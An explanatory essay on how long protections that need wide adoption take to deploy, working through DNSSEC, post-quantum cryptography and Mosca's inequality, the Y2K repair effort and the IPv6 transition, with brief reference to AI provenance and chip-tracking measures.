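# How long safety infrastructure takes to deploy, and when to start before a threat arrives

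## Deployment lead time and the basic calculation

Some protections do little good until many separate parties have installed them. An encrypted connection needs suitable software at both ends, and a signature inside a photograph helps only if cameras write such signatures and other people's software checks them. *Deployment lead time* is the time from the decision to adopt such a protection until enough parties use it for it to be effective. On the internet this can take a decade or more, so people may have to start before the threat exists and before anyone can say when it will. Engineers have faced this problem with the two-digit years in old software before 2000, the longer internet addresses of IPv6, the encryption of web traffic (HTTPS), and now the replacement of cryptography that quantum computers could break. Three proposed AI safety measures also depend on mass adoption: signed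 records of where pictures and recordings came from, verifiable identities for AI agents, and ways to know where advanced AI chips are and who uses them.

### The case of DNSSEC

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name, such as a bank's web address, into the numerical address of a server. A machine called a resolver looks up names for many users and stores the answers for reuse. In 1990 the researcher Steven Bellovin found that an attacker could plant a false answer among the stored ones. The resolver would then send its users to the wrong server, and the users could not tell. The finding stayed secret until 1995 because so much of the internet already relied on the DNS, according to the Internet Society's *Timeline*.

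The remedy was DNSSEC, which attaches a digital signature (a cryptographic proof of who issued the data and that nobody has altered it) to DNS records so that a resolver can reject forgeries. Eastlake and Kaufman published the specification, *Domain Name System Security Extensions*, in January 1997. *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), a history from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, describes what followed as "And then nothing happened", although work on the standard continued. Engineers found flaws and revised it in 1999, found in 2001 that its handling of keys might make deployment impossible, and rewrote it again by 2005.

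A forged answer has to carry the same 16-bit number as the resolver's question, and guessing that number takes 32,768 tries on average. The attack became practical when the researcher Dan Kaminsky worked out how to exploit this and related weaknesses together. On 8 July 2008 the CERT Coordination Center warned of "extremely effective exploitation techniques" in *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008). Software makers released patches that gave attackers about 16 more bits to guess. The patches made the attack impractical where operators applied them properly, but the center warned that only a change to the protocol, such as DNSSEC, could rule it out. ISC, which makes the DNS server software BIND, called DNSSEC "the only full solution" in *CVE-2008-1447* (2008). DNSSEC had been specified eleven and a half years earlier, but the root of the DNS, from which every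 chain of signatures starts, was not signed until July 2010.

APNIC found that by 2024, 9.4% of the million most popular domain names had valid signatures, and resolvers checked a signature in roughly 1% of lookups. The web survived this low adoption partly because of the patches and partly because HTTPS lets a browser verify the server, whatever address the DNS supplied. Delay in deploying a protection does less harm when a stopgap or substitute is in place, so any estimate of that harm has to account for them.

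### Arrival date, latest safe start and exposure

Three more terms turn the story into arithmetic. The *arrival date* is the date from which the threat can do the harm that the protection exists to prevent. The *latest safe start* is the last date on which deployment can begin and still finish before the threat arrives. *Exposure* is the number of years between the arrival of the threat and the completion of the protection. So:

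latest safe start = arrival date − deployment lead time

exposure = start date + deployment lead time − arrival date (or zero, if that comes out negative)

For DNSSEC, this calculation uses January 1997 as the start of deployment and July 2008 as the arrival of the threat. Deployment was still far from complete in December 2026, so the lead time is at least about thirty years and the exposure at least eighteen. The latest safe start would therefore have been in 1978 or earlier, before Paul Mockapetris invented the DNS in 1983. Since no start could have been early enough at that pace, only faster deployment would have closed the gap.

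The length of a lead time depends on where the count starts and ends. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, estimates that going from a standardised cryptographic algorithm to full integration "can take 10 to 20 years". That estimate excludes the time needed to produce the standard. NIST opened its competition for post-quantum algorithms (ones meant to resist quantum computers) in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, so counting from 2016 gives 18 to 28 years.

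### The stages of a deployment

Dividing the lead time into five stages is useful because different people control them. The table gives the event that ends each stage. The dates for post-quantum key establishment (the step in which two computers agree on a secret key for their connection) come from *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) by Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. The other dates come from the Internet Society's timeline.

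| Stage | What ends it | DNSSEC | Post-quantum key establishment on the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A standard stable enough to build on | 1997, then again in 1999 and 2005 | August 2024 |
| First working products | Ordinary software includes the protection | 1999; 2004 for the rewritten version | Experiments from 2016 |
| On by default at gatekeepers | The main gatekeepers have switched it on for their users | Partial: root signed in 2010, some large internet providers since | Cloudflare 2022, Chrome on desktop March 2024, Apple from late 2025 |
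| Majority coverage | More than half of whatever one is counting has it | Not reached | October 2025, for human traffic at Cloudflare |
| Slow last users | Everyone else can refuse the old method without cutting off anyone they need | Not reached | Not reached |

A gatekeeper is a party, such as a browser maker or a chip designer, that can turn on a protection for many others. A protection is "on by default" if it is active without any decision by the user. A single gatekeeper can change the share of a country's users who are protected. The Internet Society's *State of DNSSEC Deployment 2016* (2016) records that when the provider Claro turned on DNSSEC checking in the spring of 2015, the share of Brazilian users covered by such checking rose by about ten percentage points.

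The stages do not always come in order. DNSSEC went back to specification twice after engineers declared it finished, and Chrome switched on post-quantum key establishment five months before NIST published the final standard. Deployment may also still be far from complete after a majority of systems have adopted the new technology. Replacing SHA-1, an old algorithm for fingerprinting data, took more than a decade in some cases, according to the NIST guidance covered in The Quantum Insider's *NIST Cybersecurity Center Outlines Roadmap for Secure Migration* (2025).

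Part of the reason is that the work comes in layers. Moody and colleagues list network protocols, software libraries, security hardware, the systems that issue certificates, and the applications that depend on them. An application may have to wait until the layers below it have changed. Companies also have to build the new products before anyone can buy them, and buyers then have to fit them into their existing systems, so the delays add up.

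### How coverage turns into protection

The definition of lead time refers to "enough parties", and how many are enough depends on the protection. *Coverage* is the share of users, devices, traffic or files that a protection reaches. It can relate to safety in three ways.

- **Proportional:** each addition helps by itself. Two computers that use post-quantum key establishment have a safer connection whatever everybody else does.
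- **Threshold:** there is little benefit until most take part. Secure versions of BGP, the protocol by which networks tell each other where to send traffic, come close to this.
- **Weakest link:** one unrepaired part spoils the rest. If a higher-level domain has no DNSSEC signature, the domains beneath it cannot connect their own signatures to the root.

*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, models "total effort", where reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, and "weakest link", where it depends on the smallest effort. In either case, people who act voluntarily may do too little and rely on the work of others.

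The evidence for the BGP example is good but narrower than the word "threshold" suggests. *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (2013) reports that partial deployment provides limited average benefits over a simpler check of where a route originates when networks don't put security first in choosing routes. These networks will drop a secure route for an insecure one that looks better in other ways, which attackers can exploit. The paper also suggests that a group of networks could agree to put security first among themselves, so a small group may be able to cross the threshold before the whole internet does.

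The same rollout can leave different amounts of exposure, depending on how protection relates to coverage. In a hypothetical rollout, coverage rises from zero by five percentage points a year, reaching 100% in year 20, and the threat arrives in year 8, when coverage is 40%. If protection is proportional to coverage, the uncovered share shrinks from 60% to zero over the next twelve years, and the total harm equals that of 3.6 years with no protection. If protection begins only when coverage reaches 60%, exposure lasts four years. If protection depends on the weakest link, and so requires full coverage, exposure lasts twelve years.

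Published coverage figures need the same care, because they depend on what people count. In the autumn of 2025, Cloudflare reported post-quantum key establishment on just over 50% of the human-initiated traffic it handled, on 39% of the 100,000 most popular domains, and on 3.7% of "origins", the customers' own servers from which it fetches pages. A few browser makers had raised the first figure, but raising the last one requires a great many server operators to make changes.

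DNSSEC has a similar split. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) puts validation, the checking of signatures, at 36% in 2025 and secure delegation, meaning domains properly signed and linked to the level above, at 7%. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* (2026) attributes the validation figure largely to which resolver internet providers picked for their customers, and the delegation figure to what domain owners chose to do. Signing also varies by level of the hierarchy. In 2023, APNIC Labs figures showed that about 92% of top-level domains (.com, .nl and so on) were signed, but only 4.3% of the names under .com were.

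Where a protection needs both sides, the two shares have to be multiplied. APNIC reached its figure of about 1% by multiplying the third of users who had a checking resolver by the 3.2% of queries that concerned signed names. This assumes that users with checking resolvers look up signed names as often as everyone else. A direct count is better when one exists. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), a tabulation of Cloudflare's data, shows that 10.36% of queries in September 2026 were for signed domains and 0.54% were validated from end to end. Using the first figure as the level of protection would overstate it by a factor of nineteen.

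### Mosca's inequality

Secrets make the timing harsher. An attacker can copy encrypted traffic today, store it, and read it once a machine exists that breaks the encryption, a tactic called "harvest now, decrypt later". Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems meant to keep long-term secrets therefore have to migrate even sooner than the rest. The rule that bears Mosca's name, restated in the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* (2023), uses three lengths of time:

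- *x*, the years for which the data must stay secret
- *y*, the years that migration takes
- *z*, the years until the attack is possible

Trouble follows if *x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a clinic begins migrating to new encryption at the start of 2027. Its patient records must stay secret for ten years, the migration takes ten years (the low end of NIST's range), and the attack becomes possible at the start of 2042. The secrecy period and the migration add up to twenty years, five more than the fifteen available. Records sent under the old encryption between 2032 and 2037 will therefore still be sensitive when attackers become able to read them. Records sent before 2032 will no longer be sensitive by then, and those sent from 2037 onwards will have the new encryption. To protect all its records, the clinic needed to start by 2022, or by 2012 if migration takes twenty years.

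For a protection that guards no secrets, *x* is zero and the condition becomes *y* > *z*, so there is a problem if the deployment lead time exceeds the time until the threat arrives. Signatures are the standard example, since nobody can use a machine built in 2042 to impersonate a bank in 2030. With the clinic's dates and a ten-year lead time, the latest safe start for new signatures is 2032, which leaves five years to spare. With a twenty-year lead time, the latest safe start is again 2022, and exposure lasts five years.

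Signatures have no *x*, but this may not leave more time to migrate them, because Cloudflare expects their migration to be much harder than that of key establishment and to take longer, which makes *y* larger. Signatures also have a weakest-link problem, because an attacker with a quantum computer could impersonate any website for which browsers still accept the old kind of certificate. The inequality without *x* also applies to most of the AI measures. A provenance record, an agent's identity or a chip's location protects by being checkable when needed, and there is no stored secret for an attacker to harvest beforehand.

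### Known and unknown arrival dates

The 2042 date in the clinic example was invented, and the calculation is only as good as that date. Programmers knew the Year 2000 deadline in advance, so the latest safe start for any given repair was a specific day. Engineers had no such date for the DNS attack. They had known of the weakness for eighteen years, but CERT began to notify software makers of the new attack on 21 April 2008 and published on 8 July, eleven weeks later. That was long enough to write a patch that each operator could install independently, but far too short to deploy DNSSEC.

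Quantum computing falls between these two because the threat is foreseeable but its arrival date is uncertain. In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani (2025) surveyed 26 experts, whose answers put the chance of a computer able to break current cryptography at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. On those estimates, a fifteen-year migration of signatures begun on the day of the survey would more likely than not finish too late. Each possible arrival date has its own latest safe start, and the earliest of these may pass before the evidence shows which arrival date is right.

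## The Year 2000 repair: a deadline known decades ahead

For decades programmers stored years as two digits, so their programs could not tell 2000 from 1900. This fault became known as the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Suppose a pension program works out ages by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, and pays people from the age of 65. For someone born in 1935, it calculates:

in 1999: 99 − 35 = 64 (correct)

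in 2000: 00 − 35 = −35 (it should be 65)

The program would refuse the pension. If it ignored minus signs, it would calculate the pensioner's age as 35. Date comparisons fail too. *Computer bugs in the year 2000*, a message posted to the discussion network Usenet in January 1985, gives the example of a backup file made on 1 October 1999 and due to expire on 1 February 2000. The computer treats 00 as earlier than 99, so it deletes the file as expired the next morning.

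The short form made sense when memory was expensive. Leaving out the century saved around 1% of data space, according to Invention & Technology's *Why You Need To Understand Y2k*. Programmers also assumed that their systems would be obsolete long before 2000. The date was certain, but they misjudged how long many systems would stay in use. In 1997, US government agencies still depended on software that was 20 to 25 years old.

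### From the first warnings to the first large repairs

Bob Bemer helped create the business programming language COBOL and gave it a feature that allowed four-digit years. Taylor (1999), in *Y2K*, a history for TIME magazine, writes that Bemer and 47 other computer scientists began lobbying for four digits in 1960, without success. IBM kept two digits in its hugely successful System/360 computers of 1964, and the US National Bureau of Standards also chose two in 1967, under pressure from the Pentagon.

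Bemer's first published warning was milder than its reputation. Doran and Lott (2018), in *Guide to the Robert (Bob) Bemer papers*, credit Bemer with identifying the problem publicly. The article they cite, *What's the Date?* (1971), is mostly about the order in which to write the year, month and day. It advises "extreme caution" when machines process shortened years but never mentions the year 2000. Two-digit years were still the normal choice. American National Standards Committee X3's *Representation for Calendar Date for Machine-to-Machine Data Interchange* (1970) proposed them as the US standard, with four digits as an option. Bemer's own draft directive for General Electric that July also used two digits. Taylor dates the first widely published prediction of the crisis to 1979, when Bemer wrote about it in the magazine *Interface Age*, but few people took notice.

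Peter de Jager came across the fault in 1977 as a new computer operator at IBM and reported it to a manager, who laughed. In September 1993 he published "Doomsday 2000" in *Computerworld* (Best, *The Y2K Computer Bug*, 1999). In the article, he predicted that the problem would cost billions of dollars and blamed the industry for its reluctance to face it. Two years later he was giving more than 85 lectures a year on the subject.

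Large organisations began to act at about the same time. In 1995 IBM acknowledged the problem and announced plans to help its customers, and US federal agencies held the first meeting of a joint working group. This was sixteen years after Bemer's 1979 article and about four years before the deadline. Congress held its first hearing in April 1996.

### The US federal programme

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, designated Y2K a high-risk area in February 1997. That September it published a guide, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), which described the problem as "not technically challenging" but massive and complex. Programmers had to find and convert every two-digit date, and as The New York Review of Books noted, dates could appear in obscure places in many kinds of program. The guide divided the work into five phases, which the table lists with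 the progress and target dates that GAO recorded.

| Phase | Work | Progress or target |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Explain the problem, win the support of senior managers, appoint a team | GAO's high-risk designation, February 1997 |
| Assessment | List all systems, rank them, begin contingency plans | 12 of the 24 major agencies had finished by the end of August 1997 |
| Renovation | Convert, replace or retire each system | Government target: September 1998 |
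| Validation | Test each system alone and together with others | GAO expected this to take more than a year |
| Implementation | Put the repaired systems into service | Government target: March 1999, which 13 of the 24 agencies met |

The 12 agencies that had not finished their assessments by August 1997 accounted for about 70% of the estimated federal cost. According to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999), the 24 agencies' cost estimate rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $8.7 billion by May 1999. Their reported yearly spending rose from about $72 million in fiscal 1996 to about $830 million in 1997 and over $2.7 billion in 1998. These figures are rough because nine of the agencies did not track their actual costs separately.

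David Walker, the head of GAO, told the Senate in January 1999 that testing was taking up 50 to 70% of a project's time and resources (Walker (1999), in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*). A repaired program had to work both on its own and with every program it exchanged data with. The government had hundreds of thousands of such exchanges. For each one that was not ready, both sides had to agree on a date format, and some needed a "bridge", software that converted one format into the other.

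From May 1997 the agencies reported their progress every quarter to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). According to the first reports, 21% of "mission-critical" systems, those on which an agency's main work depends, were compliant. In December 1997 Representative Stephen Horn, who chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw the work, projected when each agency would finish at its current pace. According to a newsletter by the software consultant Ed Yourdon, preserved in Bemer's papers, Horn projected that 14 of the 24 agencies would finish late, with the Defense Department finishing in 2012 and the Energy and Labor Departments in 2019. Yourdon concluded that the government would not finish. Yet in December 1999 OMB announced that 99.9% of mission-critical systems were compliant.

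Horn's projection assumed a constant pace, but the work sped up. In February 1998 President Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, whose chair, John Koskinen, met monthly with senior managers of the agencies that were behind. That October Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency funding. Agencies could rehire retired staff without cutting their pensions or pay, and software companies sold tools that partly automated the repairs. In January 1998 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had neither a complete list of its critical systems nor a schedule, but by September 1999 GAO judged its progress excellent. The fixed date also helped. In comments printed in GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review of the whole effort, OMB called Y2K much simpler to address than computer security because it was a finite problem with a fixed deadline, whereas security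 threats keep changing.

### Ranking systems and planning for failure

The agencies had started too late to repair everything, so they had to choose which systems to fix. In its 1997 guide, GAO sorted systems into those an agency must convert or replace, those it should, and those that could wait. It also told agencies to consider when each system was likely to fail. A program that calculates future payments has to handle dates in 2000 before that year begins, and some budgets for fiscal year 2000 began in the spring or summer of 1999. The threat therefore arrived at different times for different systems, and for some well before January 2000.

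Even among the mission-critical systems, more than 2,600 still needed work in January 1999, and Walker urged agencies to put national security, the economy, and people's health, safety and finances first. In March OMB listed 42 "high-impact" programmes, later 43, including food stamps, Medicare and federal electricity supply, and gave each one a lead agency. The list directed attention to whether services would reach people. States ran ten of the programmes, so payments could still fail after a federal agency had repaired all its own computers.

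Agencies wrote contingency plans for keeping essential work going if computers failed despite the repairs, and some agencies needed them. At the Energy Department's Oak Ridge site, a program that tracked nuclear material began to label files with four-digit years, but the program that transferred the files expected two digits. Staff moved the data on magnetic tape until they had corrected the fault. A ground station that processed data from intelligence satellites failed shortly after midnight Greenwich time on 1 January. The Defense Department switched to backup procedures, which met its high-priority needs, and had the station fully working again on 3 January.

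The 99.9% figure covers only mission-critical systems, and the agencies had decided which systems those were. In May 1999 the tax service, the IRS, still expected about $125 million of Y2K costs after fiscal year 2000. Many organisations outside the government were not ready either. By mid-February 2000, Medicare's contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from healthcare providers that had not upgraded their systems.

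The repairs also delayed other work. The agency that ran Medicare delayed all or part of seven provisions of a 1997 budget law, and Congress postponed 13 tax provisions that might have kept the IRS from finishing its repairs. Several agencies stopped making other changes to their software for part of 1999 and early 2000. The $8.7 billion does not include the cost of these delays, some of which an earlier start could have avoided.

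### Was the repair necessary?

Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, so people could conclude either that the repairs had worked or that the danger had never been serious. In *The last word on Y2K* (2000), the economist W. Brian Arthur illustrated this with a parable about a medieval town whose leaders pay a lot for rat preventers, see no rats, and demand that the preventers justify the cost.

In *The Y2K scare*, another economist, Quiggin (2005), makes the fullest case that most of the money was wasted. Quiggin cites estimates that the world spent as much as $500 billion, and Australia alone 12 billion Australian dollars. Italy did far less. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the new year. Eastern European countries ignored the problem almost entirely. Yet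 none of these places suffered serious disruption, and neither did the many small firms and schools that had not prepared.

Quiggin argues that most organisations should have chosen "fix on failure", which means leaving a system alone and repairing it only if it breaks. Quiggin also argues that evidence for this was available before 2000. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, so about twice as many should have followed in 2000. No failures of critical systems were reported in 1999, which implied that there would be none in 2000 either. *An echo of Y2K* (John Q, 2009), a later blog post by Quiggin, adds that many organisations began their fiscal year 2000 well before they had finished their repairs.

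That inference is weaker than it looks, because GAO had told agencies to take expected failure dates into account, so the systems due to fail in 1999 were probably among the first repaired. A quiet 1999 would then be little evidence about the systems still awaiting repair. The inference is stronger for organisations that had barely prepared, and Quiggin notes that some of those entered fiscal 2000 without significant trouble.

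Quiggin argues that managers' incentives led many of them to overspend. A manager who argued for waiting would get little credit for the savings and might face blame, or a lawsuit, if something broke, while one who repaired everything ran almost no risk, because a quiet New Year would look like success. Lawsuits were a bigger threat in English-speaking countries, which might explain why those countries spent so much more. The explanation is plausible, but it can't show that any particular repair was unnecessary, because managers would have had the same incentives if the danger had been real.

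Defenders of the programme have offered several explanations for the lack of failures elsewhere. One, suggested by the President's Council, is that small firms had suffered failures but fixed them before anyone else noticed. In surveys before the new year, over 70% of companies said they had already experienced Y2K glitches, and the public knew about almost none of them. This is good evidence that the fault was common, and also for Quiggin's view, because it means firms could often repair the damage quickly after it occurred.

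Another explanation is that those who started late benefited from other people's work. The Senate's Y2K committee concluded that late-starting companies and countries gained enormously from the experience that others shared, much of it over the internet. Shared software would have the same effect, because once a manufacturer has repaired an accounting package, every customer can install the new version without searching for dates. Quiggin objects that this does not fit the official story, in which each organisation had to check vast numbers of individual devices, and asks why Australia did not copy Italy. Perhaps Australia could have, but if everyone had waited, there would have been no repairs to copy. Italy's low spending may therefore show that a latecomer could save money, but it does not show that the early work elsewhere was wasted.

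Some defenders also said that the less prepared countries depended less on computers. Quiggin accepts that this might be true of very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, and adds that countries with older machines should have had more trouble. Lower dependence would in any case reduce the number of failures, but not the proportion of unrepaired systems that failed.

Much of the disagreement is about how protection depends on the share of systems repaired. Walker warned that "one weak link" in a chain of dependent systems could cause cascading shutdowns. If that was right, a country with many unrepaired systems would have been in serious trouble however well it had repaired the important ones. Italy's experience counts strongly against this. It suggests that protection was closer to proportional, with each repair mainly helping the organisation that made it. If so, it was reasonable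 to leave minor systems until they broke.

A test and a later failure also showed that the fault could stop important systems. In 1993 staff at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, set their computers' clocks forward to 1 January 2000, and the system that warned of missile attacks crashed. On the real date, an FAA system that warns of dangerous winds near airports stopped working at eight sites for about two hours. The FAA reported no effect on safety, but GAO noted that the failure could have mattered in severe weather.

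Nobody can tell from this how much damage unrepaired critical systems would have done across a whole country, because Italy had repaired some of its critical systems and lower dependence on computers more plausibly explains the calm in the poorest countries. Organisations could have helped answer this by publishing how many faults their tests found, how serious each one was, and how long it would have taken to fix after a failure. Researchers could then have compared the cost of repairing each kind of system in advance with the cost of waiting. But when Quiggin looked back after 25 years in *Y2K*, he found almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the costs and benefits of the alternatives, and few people who had changed their minds.

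Even so, the two sides partly agree. Quiggin's preferred policy combined "a vigorous remediation effort for mission-critical systems" with fixing the rest only when they failed, and GAO also ranked mission-critical systems first. They differ over how much to spend on the other systems, where the evidence from Italy and from small firms supports Quiggin.

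## IPv6: thirty years to reach half of users

The shortage of internet addresses, like the Year 2000 problem, was foreseeable years ahead, but it had no fixed deadline and engineers kept finding ways to postpone it. Thirty years after they specified IPv6 as the remedy, only about half of internet users have it.

Data sent over the internet carries the numerical addresses of the sender and the receiver. Internet Protocol version 4 (IPv4), in use since 1983, has 32-bit addresses. This allows about 4.3 billion of them, fewer than the number of people alive. IPv6 has 128-bit addresses, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸, or many trillions for every person on Earth, according to GAO's *Internet Protocol Version 6* (2020), an audit of the US Defense Department's move to IPv6.

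The two versions cannot communicate directly, because a machine that has only IPv4 cannot read a 128-bit address or reply to it. An organisation that adopts IPv6 therefore has to run both versions ("dual stack") or use equipment that translates between them. It can drop IPv4 only when everyone it communicates with has IPv6.

### From the specification to half of users

In 1990 a forecast showed that one important pool of IPv4 addresses would run out in 1994. Geoff Huston, chief scientist at APNIC, explains in APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) that engineers began to hand out addresses in blocks closer to the size each network needed, and some internet providers let several machines share one address. These measures delayed the crisis from two years away to at least a decade away. IPv6 was the long-term remedy, but its designers gave little thought to the transition because they expected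 IPv6 to take off as IPv4 had. Huston recalls in *What's going on with IPv6* (2025) that nobody in the early 1990s could conceive of a transition longer than five years.

*The Nine Lives of an Early Adopter* (Monga and Buraglio, 2026) is the source for the table's specification and launch dates. The other dates come from GAO's audit, *Google's IPv6 Traffic Hits 5% Globally* (York, 2014), and *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026).

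| Date | Event | Years since the first specification |
|---|---|---|
| December 1995 | First specification of IPv6 | 0 |
| February 2011 | The central pool of IPv4 addresses runs out | 15 |
| 6 June 2012 | World IPv6 Launch, when large websites and internet providers switch on IPv6 permanently | 16 |
| 2 December 2014 | 5% of Google's users reach it over IPv6 | 19 |
| 28 March 2026 | 50.1% of Google's users reach it over IPv6 | 30 |

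IPv6 took longer to reach its first 5% of users than to add the next 45%. Makers of operating systems added IPv6 early, but the networks between computers still ran IPv4. Engineers tried to bridge the gap with "tunnels", which wrap IPv6 data inside IPv4 data. One automatic method failed in 20 to 30% of attempts and another in about 40%, and the failures damaged the reputation of IPv6 itself. When smartphones arrived, running both protocols on a 3G network cost too much, so operators connected early smartphones over IPv4. 4G removed the extra cost. APNIC measured a rise in IPv6 use from 0.5% of users in 2012 to 17.4% at the start of 2018.

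The plan was to equip every network with IPv6 before IPv4 addresses ran out. If we count February 2011 as the date the threat arrived, deployment had hardly begun by then, and the exposure has lasted fifteen years so far. At the pace IPv6 was actually deployed, reaching even half of users by 2011 would have required starting in late 1980, before IPv4 came into use. The internet still kept growing after 2011 because network operators had a substitute.

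### Address sharing and the reasons to wait

An operator that adopted IPv6 paid up front for equipment, training and testing, but its network became no faster or more secure, because IPv6 changed little except the length of addresses. The main benefit was avoiding a future shortage of addresses, and that depended on others adopting IPv6 too. Software makers had little reason to support IPv6 until computers had it, computer makers until internet providers carried it, and providers until there was software to use it. According to slides from a talk that APNIC (2013) published, the system for distributing addresses also deliberately avoided price signals, so the coming shortage did not make addresses more expensive.

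Network Address Translation (NAT) let many devices share one address. A home router gives each device a private address that works only inside the home. When a device contacts a website, the router replaces the private address with the home's single public one, adds a 16-bit number, and records which device that number stands for. The reply carries the same number, so the router can pass it to the right device. Internet providers now use the same method to share an address among many households. Websites can share addresses too, because a browser sends the site's name when it opens an encrypted connection. By late 2024, some 20 billion devices were using about 3 billion IPv4 addresses, roughly seven devices per address.

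NAT won because an operator could install it alone and benefit immediately. The market for second-hand IPv4 addresses shows how well it worked. After a sharp rise in 2021, the price settled at about $30 to $40 per address, and Huston concludes that buyers were no longer paying extra for scarcity. IPv6 also eased the shortage, since each network that adopts it needs fewer shared IPv4 addresses for its users, and this made it easier for other networks to wait.

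Sharing an address causes problems, including for people who did not choose it. A website that receives a flood of requests from one address cannot easily tell whether they come from an attacker or from hundreds of households behind one NAT. It may block everyone using that address or make them solve puzzles to prove they are human. NAT also makes it harder for two people's devices to connect directly, so programmers have to write extra software to get around it.

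### Why the 2026 figures range from 10% to 50%

Google has measured IPv6 use at 50% of its users. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives a lower figure for the world's internet users, 42% on 23 April 2026. APNIC places a small test inside online advertisements, works out each country's IPv6 share, and weights it by the country's estimated number of internet users. Its country figures mostly agree with Google's, so APNIC attributes the gap in the world total to this weighting.

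The Internet Society averages figures from APNIC, Google, Cloudflare and Facebook, and Ford puts that average at 43%. If this is a simple average, Cloudflare's and Facebook's figures must average about 40%. Cloudflare counts requests to the websites it carries, so a person or program that makes many requests counts many times.

Another possible gap is China, which Google's statistics leave out. Jordi Palet, commenting on APNIC's article, guessed that including it would raise the total to between 65% and 75%. But APNIC's figure, which gives China a large weight, is lower than Google's.

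The network engineer Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, reports that IPv6 made up only about 10% of traffic at the Seattle Internet Exchange, where networks pass traffic to one another. Bush argues that Google's number reflects people watching YouTube, not the internet as a whole. Palet's comment partly explains the gap. Large video and software companies have adopted IPv6, and they keep copies of their files inside internet providers' networks. A film may cross the exchange once and then reach thousands of homes over IPv6 without crossing it again. The exchange figure therefore understates how much people use IPv6, while Google's figure is weak evidence of how much companies use it in their networks and servers. Bush looked at only one exchange, so 10% may not be typical.

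A user counted as having IPv6 in all these measurements may still need IPv4. In 2024, only 47% of the 1,000 most popular websites were reachable over IPv6.

### What operators and regulators changed

National shares differ much more than the world totals do. Ford lists France at 73% and India at 72%, compared with 10% for Spain and 4% for Egypt. These countries had the same specification and could buy the same equipment, so the difference must come from how their operators used them.

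In India much of the change came from Reliance Jio, a new mobile operator. Established operators wanted to earn back what they had spent on IPv4 networks, but a newcomer had no such investment to recover, and APNIC says that making IPv6 the main protocol could lower its total costs. In France the telecoms regulator, Arcep, required holders of licences for the main 5G band to support IPv6 on their mobile networks from the end of 2020. Home broadband can also change quickly where the provider manages its customers' routers centrally, as APNIC notes in a podcast summary, because the provider can then switch on IPv6 without households having to do anything.

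One operator can adopt IPv6 much faster than the rest of its country. In December 2014, about 12% of Google's users in the United States had IPv6, but the share on Verizon Wireless was 59.4% because its 4G network used it. Large operators in Spain and Egypt may have enough IPv4 addresses and no rule pushing them to change, which would explain those countries' low figures, but the national totals cannot confirm this.

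### The US government's missed deadlines

The US government tried to create demand by setting deadlines for its own agencies. In August 2005 OMB told them to make their backbone networks, the central links between their sites, able to carry IPv6 by 30 June 2008. By April 2006, ten of the 24 major agencies still had no IPv6 policies or means of enforcing them, according to GAO's *Internet Protocol Version 6* (2006). Department of Homeland Security officials told auditors there was "little incentive" to proceed because few applications used the new features, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Must Address Internet Protocol Version 6 Challenges* (2008). The Defense Department met the 2008 requirement with a demonstration, then switched IPv6 off again because it lacked trained staff and feared security risks. It could do this because OMB had only required agencies to show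 that IPv6 worked.

In 2010 OMB set harder targets. Agencies had to put IPv6 on their public servers by the end of September 2012 and on internal software that contacts such servers by September 2014. Route Fifty's *Graded on a curve* (2012) reported that most missed the first date, although the number with IPv6 had grown from about 11 to more than 250 in a year, with a surge in the last days. The next spring, the company Nephos6 (2013) presented NIST measurements that put the share with IPv6 at 28.7% for web services and 15.6% for mail.

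In a third memorandum, *Completing the Transition to Internet Protocol Version 6 (IPv6)* (Vought, 2020), OMB called running both protocols, or dual stack, "overly complex to maintain and unnecessary". It wanted 20% of the devices and systems on federal networks to run on IPv6 alone by the end of fiscal year 2023, 50% a year later and 80% by 30 September 2025. In October 2022 the Energy Department had the highest share among the departments that had reported, at about 1.2%, and the next highest was below 0.01%, according to *US Government & FNAL IPv6 Update* (DeMar and Buraglio, 2022).

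TIGTA's *The IRS Is Not Meeting Key Federal Requirements* (2024) found that the IRS missed the 20% target. The IRS had instead worked towards making 85% of its equipment dual stack by December 2023. It had no record of the IPv6-only trial due by September 2021, and ran one in December 2023 after the auditors asked for evidence. There are no published totals for the final deadline. In HSToday's *If Not Now, When?*, a former co-chair of the federal IPv6 task force wrote that no agency had announced reaching 80% by October 2025, and inferred from this that they had fallen well short. That inference is reasonable given the earlier figures.

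The same article attributes the delays to old systems, tight budgets, incomplete products, a shortage of skilled staff, and the lack of any penalty for missing a date. The lack of a penalty is the clearest difference from Y2K, which OMB also oversaw. Agencies risked the failure of their own programs if they missed the Y2K deadline, but could miss an IPv6 deadline and carry on as before. Part of the 2020 target was also outside their control. ESnet, the Energy Department's research network, pointed out that agencies had to keep IPv4 for any partner without IPv6. OMB had accepted this for public services and allowed IPv4 to remain at the outer edge of a network that ran on IPv6 inside.

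One supplier has since provided much of the IPv6 on public government websites. IPinfo's *The State of IPv6 Across US Government* found IPv6 on 20.4% of 13,338 .gov domains, and Cloudflare served 70.8% of those that had it. Cloudflare turns IPv6 on by default, so its customers got it without running their own projects. The count includes states, counties and towns, which OMB's deadlines did not bind, so it does not measure federal agencies' compliance.

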